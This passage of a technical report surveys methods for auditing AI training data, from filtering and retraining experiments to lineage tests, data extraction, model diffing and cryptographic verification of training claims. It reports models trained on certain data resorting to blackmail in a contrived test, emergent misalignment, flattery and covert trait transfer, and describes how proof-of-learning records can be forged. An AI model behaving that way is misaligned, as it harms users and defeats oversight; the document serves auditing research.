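*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, by Rosser and Lee, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B from its mid-trained checkpoint on 25,000 SFT examples and studied seven behaviors, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible, then retrained the model. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Under 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

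The ranking methods do work to some extent. Rosser and Lee also trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then used each method to choose half the data to remove.

| How they chose what to remove | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.9% |
| Influence scores (EK-FAC) | 12.2% |
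| Trait-scoring probe | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 0% |

Deletion worked here because the cause was concentrated in one set of examples. The other habits may have had no such source. They also appeared, some more weakly, after training on coding problems alone, and Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in mid-training. Their small training set and simplified method may exaggerate the difficulty. Still, the behavior in Goodfire's study was also a form of refusal, so the successes so far come mainly from refusals and from data known to be bad, and flattery may be harder to remove.

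Researchers at Google DeepMind got around part of this problem by replacing answers instead of deleting them. For *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, they trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. When the answers came from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. When it was trained on OLMo's original answers to the same prompts, which came from two other models, it largely did neither.

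The team then replaced only some of Gemini's answers with OLMo's. Doing this for the 7% of prompts where either answer mentioned a date removed the confusion about dates, and doing it for the 5% that involved role-play removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect, apparently because the model picked up the behavior from the remaining Gemini answers. An auditor who tried only deletion would have wrongly concluded that the data wasn't the cause.

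Retraining is also expensive. The experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used retraining to check influence scores, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly $14,000 at the chip price Goodfire assumes. Checkpoints between stages reduce the cost, because an auditor can repeat preference training from the SFT checkpoint without redoing pretraining.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor gives 1,000 prompts to each of a model's checkpoints and counts the replies that flatter the user.

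| Checkpoint | Flattering replies | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 4% | |
| After SFT | 6% | +2 ± 1.9 points |
| After preference training | 21% | +15 ± 2.9 points |
| After RL | 23% | +2 ± 3.6 points |

The interval for the largest change comes from

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 1,000) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 points either way. Preference training therefore raised the rate by something like 12 to 18 points on prompts of this kind. The rise after SFT is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one after RL may be noise. (The calculation treats the samples as independent. With the same prompts at every stage, a paired comparison would usually give narrower intervals.)

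The auditor suspects the 8% of preference pairs in which the preferred answer praises the user. Repeating preference training from the SFT checkpoint without these pairs lowers the rate to 9%, a drop of 12 points with an interval of about 3 points. This is good evidence that the pairs contributed to the 15-point jump, and they may account for most of it. The remaining 3-point rise, from 6% to 9%, has an interval of about 2.3 points, so something else in preference training probably contributed a little.

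Those intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs. Two runs on identical data can behave differently because of the order of the examples and other random choices. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, and a 12-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference has one of about 8.5, and a 12-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. The auditor should train both versions several times, and also train a version with a random 8% of pairs removed to check that the smaller dataset isn't causing the gap.

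The stages may also interact. Suppose that removing flattering examples from SFT, while keeping all the preference pairs, lowers the rate after preference training from 21% to 10%. The SFT examples would then account for 11 points and the preference pairs for 12, a total of 23 points when the rate was only 21%. This can happen if SFT teaches the model a flattering style and preference training makes it common. Removing either one prevents more than half of the flattery, so the flattery can't be divided into a percentage caused by each. Testing all four combinations of original and cleaned data would reveal the interaction.

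Finally, the 9% was measured on the checkpoint after preference training, before RL. RL could bring the flattery back, so the auditor would also need to repeat RL on the new checkpoint before recommending the fix.

### Causes that don't resemble the behavior

An auditor who searches training data for examples that resemble a fault can miss its cause. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example changes how a model behaves in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws, after which the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. The code alone wasn't enough to predict what the model would learn.

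In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Paulo and colleagues got about the same effect from only 5% of their bad career advice, roughly 300 examples, as from all of it.

Why it happens is still disputed. One theory is that the model already has a representation of a harmful character, and that training on bad examples strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this theory with an experiment. Blocking a small set of directions in the model's activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0, and adding them to a model not trained on the bad examples raised it to as much as 45.4%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open,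 and cites evidence that the measured rate depends heavily on which model judges the answers and on the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. Percentages from different studies are therefore not comparable.

An auditor therefore needs to search the training data by quality as well as by topic. If a model gives cruel advice about relationships, the cause could be careless training examples about money or code. A reader can still recognize such examples as bad. In Rosser and Lee's test, the language model identified 97% of the risky financial advice.

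Reading the training data helps much less with subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. Nief, Fu and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but three-digit numbers and separators, trained a student on 10,000 of the rest, and asked it for its favorite animal. When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the rate at which a Qwen model named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

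The result was fragile. The rate was only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect also disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did observe the effect with full training in a model of 160 million parameters, so LoRA isn't necessary for it.

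Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. When they do, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs tends to move it toward the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the view that this shared start is necessary. After training on number lists from an OLMo teacher, a Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. There was also no clear transfer from a Qwen teacher to an OLMo student.

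Tang and colleagues tested the condition more thoroughly by training thousands of small students. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than did every comparable student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students in that group.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
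|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits therefore transfer through number lists far more strongly when teacher and student share a base model, but weak transfer can occur without one. These figures may not apply to a commercial model, because the experiments used small models with harmless preferences, and many of the students had trained for so long that their language ability suffered. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that preference labels can also carry a trait, although the results varied by animal.

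To judge this risk, an auditor needs to know which model wrote the data and which base model that model was trained from. K2-Horizon's main teachers have different base models from its own, so it is more likely to have picked up their habits by imitation than through hidden signals. The specialists that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled into their own final models presumably share a base with those models, and hidden signals transfer most strongly when the base is shared.

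Both companies also used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher supplies only probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed this way too, even after they screened the text for any mention of the animal. The transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student shared a base model. In one version of the experiment, leaving animal names out of the probability comparison sharply reduced the transfer. Much of the signal was evidently in the probabilities the teacher gave to words that never appeared in the text. An auditor would need the teacher's weights to look for it there.

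## What can outsiders recover without disclosure?

Because anyone can examine an open-weight model's weights, outsiders can recover a good deal about its training without the developer's documents. They can tell very reliably whether the model started from another public model, extract some of the prompts used in post-training, and often recognize a narrow fine-tune. They are much worse at identifying teacher models. These methods require very different kinds of access.

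| What the outsider wants to know | What the method needs | Does it need an earlier checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Do two models share a common origin? | Both models' weights | Only if that checkpoint is the suspected parent |
| Does a model behind an online service descend from a known one? | Answers from both, usually with unrelated models for comparison | The suspected parent |
| The same, with an exact error rate | The suspected parent's training data in its original order | No |
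| Which prompts did post-training use? | The final weights | No |
| Which public texts would have a similar effect to the fine-tuning data? | The weights before and after, and a large pool of text | Yes |
| What was a narrow fine-tune about? | The weights before and after | Yes |

### Finding the base model

The best evidence concerns lineage. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether two models began from separate random weights. The test relies on the arbitrary numbering of a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. Nothing makes unit 17 in one model resemble unit 17 in a separately trained model, but a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's numbering along with its weights.

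To test for this, an auditor renumbers one model's units at random many times and measures each time how similar the two models' weights are. If the models are independent, the original numbering is just another random one and could rank anywhere among the shuffled copies. The p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models are independent, is

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1),

where T is the number of shuffled copies and k is how many of them are at least as similar as the original. With 999 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies, so their smallest was 0.01.

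Another test can produce smaller p-values without more shuffling. It pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checks whether the pairs follow the original numbering. A standard formula turns the result into a p-value for each layer, and these p-values can then be combined.

The tests covered 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 pairs with a shared origin. They did so even though one of the models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens starting from Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. Shared training data did not cause false alarms. The tests correctly identified two OLMo models as independent when they had trained on the same dataset but started from different random weights.

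Comparing the models' predictions was less reliable than comparing their weights. Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two independently trained models differed from each other.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, and found that it was not independent of Llama 2 70B. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already acknowledged in 2024 that the company retrained the model from Llama 2. The test confirmed his admission, but it would have given the same result if Mistral had denied the connection.

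A developer could try to hide a model's origin by renumbering its units after training, which would defeat the test without changing the model's behavior. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that compares two parts of each layer that have to be renumbered together. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on 141 pairs of independently trained models were distributed much as p-values should be. It still detected the link between Llama 2 and a descendant after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably kept when it shrank that model to make Llama 3.2 3B.

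Neither version can tell a parent from a sibling, since both share an origin with the model under test. An auditor also needs the weights of the candidate base model. Where the European index lists a model's base as unspecified, an auditor could test the model against every public candidate. If none matched, the developer probably trained its own base model, but an unreleased base from another company would produce the same result.

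### Lineage from answers alone

Some companies offer a modified open-weight model through an online service without releasing the new weights. Outsiders can then test its lineage by comparing its answers with those of the suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave pairs of models random prompts and counted how often both produced the same next token. Since unrelated models sometimes agree too, they also compared the suspect model with several unrelated controls, and reported a link only if the suspect agreed with its suspected parent significantly more often than with every control. On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real links. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

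The method from Nikolić and colleagues did much worse in a later comparison. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) found that it identified only 19.4% of related pairs when each method could wrongly link 1% of unrelated pairs. Much of the problem was formatting, because many comparisons gave the parent plain text and the suspect a chat prompt. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods found 81.6% of related pairs.

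Zhang and colleagues' own method, Stemma, found 87.8% in the main comparison. It uses multiple-choice questions to which the suspected parent consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. Many models answer a question correctly, so a shared mistake is better evidence of a link than a shared correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of 40 questions chosen this way. Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues count as unrelated, matched on 10, about what guessing among four options would produce.

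Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most of Stemma's findings could be wrong if an auditor checks many pairs and few are related. If 10 of 1,000 pairs were related, for example, Stemma would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about ten others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using its scores as the only basis for an accusation. They also did not test it against a developer who knew the method and trained the model to answer its questions differently.

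*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a stronger guarantee, but it works only if the parent model's developer has kept a training record. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than earlier text. If a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to examples that came later in the parent's training, it probably descends from that parent. Because the developer shuffled the examples at random, an independent model would show this pattern only by chance, and the p-value is exact whatever the data contains. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models tested.

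Anyone can run this test on OLMo or Pythia because their training data is public in the order it was used, but only the developers can run it on Llama or Qwen. A detailed training record therefore helps trace models derived from a release as well as the release itself.

### Detecting teachers

A student model can learn from a teacher model's text without inheriting any of the teacher's weights, which makes a teacher much harder to identify than a parent. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent, so their tests can't rule out distillation. The remaining evidence is the models' behavior. Zhang and colleagues include distilled models among the related ones in their benchmark, but the 87.8% covers fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models together, so it isn't a success rate for identifying teachers.

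False positives are also a greater danger here. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models can behave more like each other than like their own descendants if their training data is similar. Two developers might have trained their models on the same public chat logs or the same third model's outputs. Either would make the models' answers similar, even if neither model was trained on the other's.

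Outsiders can do little to settle the allegation that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Stemma selects its questions using the suspected teacher's probabilities for each possible answer, which OpenAI and Anthropic have but outside auditors generally do not. With the companies' help, an auditor could test whether GLM-5.2 shares unusual mistakes with either model. A match would still not show whether Z.ai collected that model's answers itself, bought a dataset containing them or picked them up from public web pages. The companies' records of who queried their models might be more informative than any test of GLM-5.2.

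### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face displays family trees of models, but these depend on an optional model card field where uploaders name the base model. If an uploader leaves it blank, the model appears without a parent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. One missing entry near the top of a tree can therefore hide the origin of every model below it.

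Weight tests could fill in many of these gaps. Casper and colleagues cite work that reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone. Testing every pair would be impractical, since a million models make about 500 billion pairs. But most fine-tunes start from a small number of popular base models, so checking those first would cover much of the site. This would help an auditor who finds a fault in a base model warn people who use its descendants. Weight tests would not reveal the hidden heritage that Chae and colleagues described, because a model trained on another's answers need not share any of its weights.

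### Extracting the training examples

Outsiders can also get a model to repeat some of its post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave a model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it continue. Developers usually introduce these markers in post-training, so the model tends to write something resembling a post-training prompt. The tool that exposed the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers in *AuditBench* worked similarly. The method works on downloaded weights because the auditor controls the exact input, and it needs no earlier checkpoint.

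Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts with OLMo 2 13B and looked for the closest match to each among the model's 939,000 SFT examples. A character-by-character comparison suggested that the model had memorized almost nothing. Comparing the texts by meaning, using a model that turns text into vectors, found at least ten times as much memorization. In one case, OLMo reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its worked answer but changed all the incorrect choices. The match scored 0.70 by characters and 0.99 by meaning, and anything above 0.95 counted as memorized.

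That standard suits someone who wants to copy a model's abilities, but it may be too loose for a safety audit, because two answers can have nearly the same meaning while only one flatters the user.

Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B also repeated questions from its reinforcement learning (RL) training word for word in some of the 100,000 texts it generated. This is more surprising because RL rewards good answers rather than reciting the question. RL had raised the probability of generating some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

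To test how much of the data they had captured, Barbero and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples. On most benchmarks, it performed about as well as the same model trained on the real SFT data, but it scored only 50% on instruction following, compared with 66%. They suspect that the extracted set had too few instruction-following examples. The model was more likely to repeat examples that resembled text from earlier in training or that appeared in several versions, so if a few unusual examples caused a fault, they may be among the least likely to be extracted.

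The larger problem for an auditor is confirming that a model's output matches its training data. Barbero and colleagues could do this for OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero because the developers had published their data. They also tried the method on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which produced a plausible question about a Python error and some reasoning about nested square roots. Only Alibaba can say whether either came from its training data. An auditor can still use such texts as leads and test how the model responds to similar prompts.

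### Finding substitutes for the data

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of searching for public text that would have the same effect on a model as the hidden fine-tuning data. The method calculates how training on each candidate text would change the base model's weights, then picks a set of texts whose combined effect would move those weights toward the fine-tuned model's. It requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and assumes the outsider knows some details of the training, such as the optimizer.

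They tried it first on GPT-2 models fine-tuned to classify text, using Wikipedia passages as the pool.

| Task | Accuracy after training on random passages | On the selected passages | On the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected text hardly resembles the real data, and for an auditor that matters more than how well it works for training. In a further experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the selected text was much better for training than random text, but by Morris and colleagues' measure it was barely closer to the real data (a distance of 1.329, compared with 1.331 for random text). An auditor who found cruel jokes among the selected texts therefore could not conclude that the developer had trained on them. The method is more useful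 when the pool might contain some of the real data. It may then be able to pick out some of that data, which could help show that a developer had used a particular public dataset.

### Rare tokens in gpt-oss

The weights sometimes contain clues about pretraining. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models describes the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text, focused on science, coding and general knowledge and filtered for harmful content. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) looks for more detail in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. About 936 tokens had unusually small numbers, probably because they never occurred in training. Some Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites had unusually large ones.

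Finke asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate 50 of these phrases, four times each. Some models recognized phrases that others didn't, and all of them recognized a few of the same phrases. A model could hardly translate one of these tokens without having seen it, so this is fairly good evidence that the phrases occurred somewhere in training, but weak evidence of where they came from. Phrases with more search results on GitHub were more likely to be recognized (a correlation of 0.45), but those phrases may also be more common elsewhere.

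The size of the numbers is weaker evidence. One reader objected that many things affect it and that only retraining experiments could separate them. Finke's reading of the small numbers also depends on OpenAI having used a particular method of shrinking unused weights during training, which it may not have. The finding is also too narrow for most audits. It suggests that some spam got through OpenAI's filters, but doesn't show how much did or whether it affected the model's behavior.

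### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing, which compares the internal activations of two versions of a model, can reveal the subject of a model's fine-tuning without access to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of each. They then translated that difference into words and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate its effect. For one model, which had been trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", even though the web texts were unrelated to baking.

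They gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. With up to five questions to the models, it identified the general aim for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. This standard was fairly low, since naming the topic of the false facts was enough. When specific details were required, the first agent succeeded for 30% of the models and the chat-only agent for 1%.

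The method needs an earlier checkpoint, but not necessarily the one from just before the fine-tune. In a smaller test, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model, which had none of the developer's ordinary post-training, and the agent did about as well. That is encouraging for auditors of models on Hugging Face, who may have the base model but not every later checkpoint.

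The results are less encouraging for auditors of a major release, because ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Even in the narrow fine-tunes, the traces faded as Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated web text, and once half the data was unrelated, the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim of the fine-tune. They think the traces come from overfitting to data on a single subject. The SFT data for a model such as DeepSeek-V4 covers many subjects, so a small set of flattering examples would be much harder to find this way. The method is best suited to catching a specialized fine-tune that someone has presented as a general-purpose model.

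### What remains hidden

None of this work recovers the instructions that developers gave to human raters. Those instructions affect the weights only through the raters' choices, and different instructions can lead to the same choices. Examples that a developer filtered out before training leave even less to find, because the model was never trained on them. The model was trained on the rejected answers in preference pairs, but preference training generally makes those answers less likely relative to the preferred ones, so letting the model write freely is a poor way to look for them. Barbero and colleagues did not try to extract OLMo 2's preference pairs.

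In theory, an auditor with checkpoints from just before and just after RL could partly recover the rewards by inverting the formula from Bhalla and colleagues. If training multiplied the odds of a flattering answer over a plain one by 7.4, the flattering answer must have scored 2β higher, where β is the setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. That difference is 0.2 points if β was 0.1 and 0.8 points if β was 0.4, and the auditor can't determine β from the weights. Few developers release both checkpoints, and even a perfect calculation would give only scores for particular answers, not the rubric or program that produced them.

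The order of the training steps is just as hard to establish. Finke noticed that words common in code and reasoning had some of the largest embeddings in gpt-oss, and suggested that RL on coding might have come last. But he also suggested that training may just change the embeddings of those words more. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that the order of examples leaves a trace in the weights, but their test checks whether a model fits a known order, and they did not try to reconstruct an undisclosed one.

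## How can a developer's account be checked?

The dataset published with a model may be an earlier version of the one used in training, or lack examples that the developer added late or removed before release. If an auditor searches the published dataset for the source of a fault and finds nothing, the fault may have another cause, or the relevant examples may be missing. An auditor who also has the code may still be unable to reproduce the model's weights. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the weights also depend on settings, random numbers, software versions and hardware. Even a release with every component in the Model Openness Framework doesn't guarantee that a rebuilt model will have identical weights.

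### Repeating the whole run

Most auditors can't afford to repeat the whole training run and compare the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud write in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

Repeating the training honestly can also produce different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A graphics chip (GPU) splits its sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training on three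 types of NVIDIA GPU produced different weights even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings.

A developer can let an auditor reproduce its training on a different chip by computing at higher precision than necessary, rounding the intermediate results, and logging which way it rounded the ones that could go either way. An auditor who reruns the training with the same rounding decisions gets identical weights. This worked for an image model with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. If the two sides' weights differ, they can find where the runs diverged by comparing their checkpoints from halfway through training, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 checkpoints, and a judge then has to rerun only the short interval between two checkpoints.

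Making training exactly repeatable slows it down. *DASH* (2026) reports that a deterministic version of attention, one of a language model's main calculations, can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and proposes a schedule that recovers part of the loss. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, because engineers need it to diagnose failed runs, so some developers may already be able to repeat their own training exactly. Hatta still thinks fully rebuilding a trillion-parameter model is unrealistic at 2026 prices, and suggests that outsiders rebuild only samples of the run.

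### Hashes and signed records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a dataset while keeping the dataset private. If the developer later shows an auditor an altered version, its hash won't match the published one.

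For a large dataset, the developer can hash each document, then hash the results in pairs until only one hash remains (a Merkle tree). To prove that one document in a million belongs to the set, the developer has to reveal only that document and about 20 hashes. If the developer publishes the final hash only after an auditor has complained, it could have cleaned up the dataset first. Even an early hash shows only that the files haven't changed, and the developer may have trained on something else.

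A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing models of any size and format. If Moonshot signed Kimi K3 with it, users could confirm that their copy matched the one Moonshot released.

Signed records can also cover the steps before release. Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA and Sigstore, two systems used for ordinary software, to machine learning models. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, explain how these systems work together. SLSA includes a format for recording how someone produced a file, and Sigstore supplies signing credentials and a public log. A third system, in-toto, lets a verifier check that the expected parties carried out the expected steps in the right order. For a model, one record might state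 that a particular filtering program turned dataset A into dataset B, and the next that a training program used dataset B to turn one checkpoint into another. Each record would contain the hashes of its inputs and outputs, so a verifier could notice a missing step. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, aims for tamper-proof records of this kind.

Signed records are good for detecting tampering by third parties and accidental mix-ups between versions. But a developer can sign a false statement, so an auditor who doubts the developer needs evidence from another source.

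### Protected hardware

Some processors can produce evidence for checking a developer's account. They can set aside an area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read or change. The processor hashes the software loaded there and signs the result using a key protected by the hardware. The software can add the hashes of its own inputs and outputs to the signed report. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the data, that a known training program had turned a particular dataset into a particular checkpoint.

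Fine-tuning in protected memory is fairly fast. Spoczynski and colleagues cite experiments with models such as Llama 2 in which it reduced performance by less than 10%. They tested their own system, which combines protected hardware with signed records, by fine-tuning two small language models.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report describes the software only as it was at the start of the run. If someone exploits a flaw in a library such as PyTorch during the run and replaces the weights, the report will still look correct. The paper's system also monitors the program while it runs. With this system, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks, but the tests covered models answering requests rather than training.

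Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware. That is reasonable for a company renting machines from a cloud provider it trusts, but a developer under audit may own the machines and have unlimited access to them. Srivastava and colleagues say that extracting the signing key from a single GPU would destroy all the guarantees.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker, and let a developer prove that it carried out a specified calculation on committed data without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the developer first rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations. The developer commits to all the intermediate values and then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if the equations didn't hold. Checking a proof takes seconds at most,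 but producing one is extremely slow.

*zkDL* (2023) presented what it described as the first such proof for training a deep neural network. Proofs have since reached much larger models, but only for LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved single LoRA steps on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step used one example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds to generate the commitments. Xia and colleagues put proving a step at about 1,000 times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per example, proving one pass through OLMo 2 13B's 939,000 SFT examples would take a single GPU more than seven years, even without the commitments. Many GPUs could share the work, but ordinary SFT would be harder to prove than LoRA because it updates all the weights.

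*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that ties the proof to a committed dataset and rules for using it. Swapping in an unapproved example, skipping an update or changing a setting should make the proof fail. Xia and colleagues report that this system takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but its developers did not report the model's size.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving instead that a committed checkpoint achieves a stated score on text the auditor picks afterward. This took 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model for the parts of the calculation the paper covered. Such a proof would help an auditor of a closed model, but anyone can run an open-weight model and measure the score directly.

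The proofs may also reveal too much for developers who want to protect trade secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they conceal the data and the weights but not the training procedure, which a verifier must know to check the proof. An open-weight model's weights are already public, and the procedure may be what its developer most wants to keep private.

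### Rerunning parts of the training

Repeating a few short stretches of training takes much less computation than proving or repeating all of it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed such partial checks, using hashed data and checkpoints, and *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a similar method for proving who had trained a model. The developer saves regular checkpoints and records which examples it used between them. A verifier picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded examples and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

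The comparison has to allow for rounding differences. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the error as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where w is the starting weights, w′ the developer's claimed final weights and ŵ the verifier's result. A perfect match gives 0. A developer that skipped the segment and saved the same checkpoint twice would get 1.

Researchers soon found ways to forge these records. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes forged records that pass the check despite containing impossible updates, and others that look valid but take less computation to produce than honest training. Some attacks exploit the check's allowance for rounding, while others use specially chosen starting weights or join two unrelated runs.

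Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, proof-of-training-data, under which a developer should be unable to pass with a false dataset even if it spends more than the original training cost. One of their defenses computes the random seed for training from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings and s_rand is a number the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single example changes both, so a developer can't train a model first and then construct a more respectable dataset that produces the same weights.

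Their other defense, like Kuditipudi and colleagues' lineage test, relies on the fact that a model's memorization of training examples fades. If the record is accurate, memorization of a segment's examples should be strongest in the checkpoint right after that segment. Testing 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% of the original computing. In experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, checking for this pattern exposed skipped data and joined runs. It can't expose added data, because the verifier doesn't know which extra examples to test. Rerunning a segment did reveal additions as small as 5%, but the verifier would have to pick a segment where data was added.

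*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports tests on the largest models so far, with up to 2 billion parameters. The software records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every update, in a chain of signed entries, and repeats about 1% of updates, chosen at random, during the run. This made training take up to 19% longer. When the researchers spread undeclared data evenly through training, in amounts large enough to poison a model, the software detected it almost every time. The practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and on the assumption that the developer can't alter or imitate it.

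### Which segments to check

Suppose that a training record has 100 equal segments, the developer has falsified five, and a verifier reruns 20 at random. The chance of missing all five is

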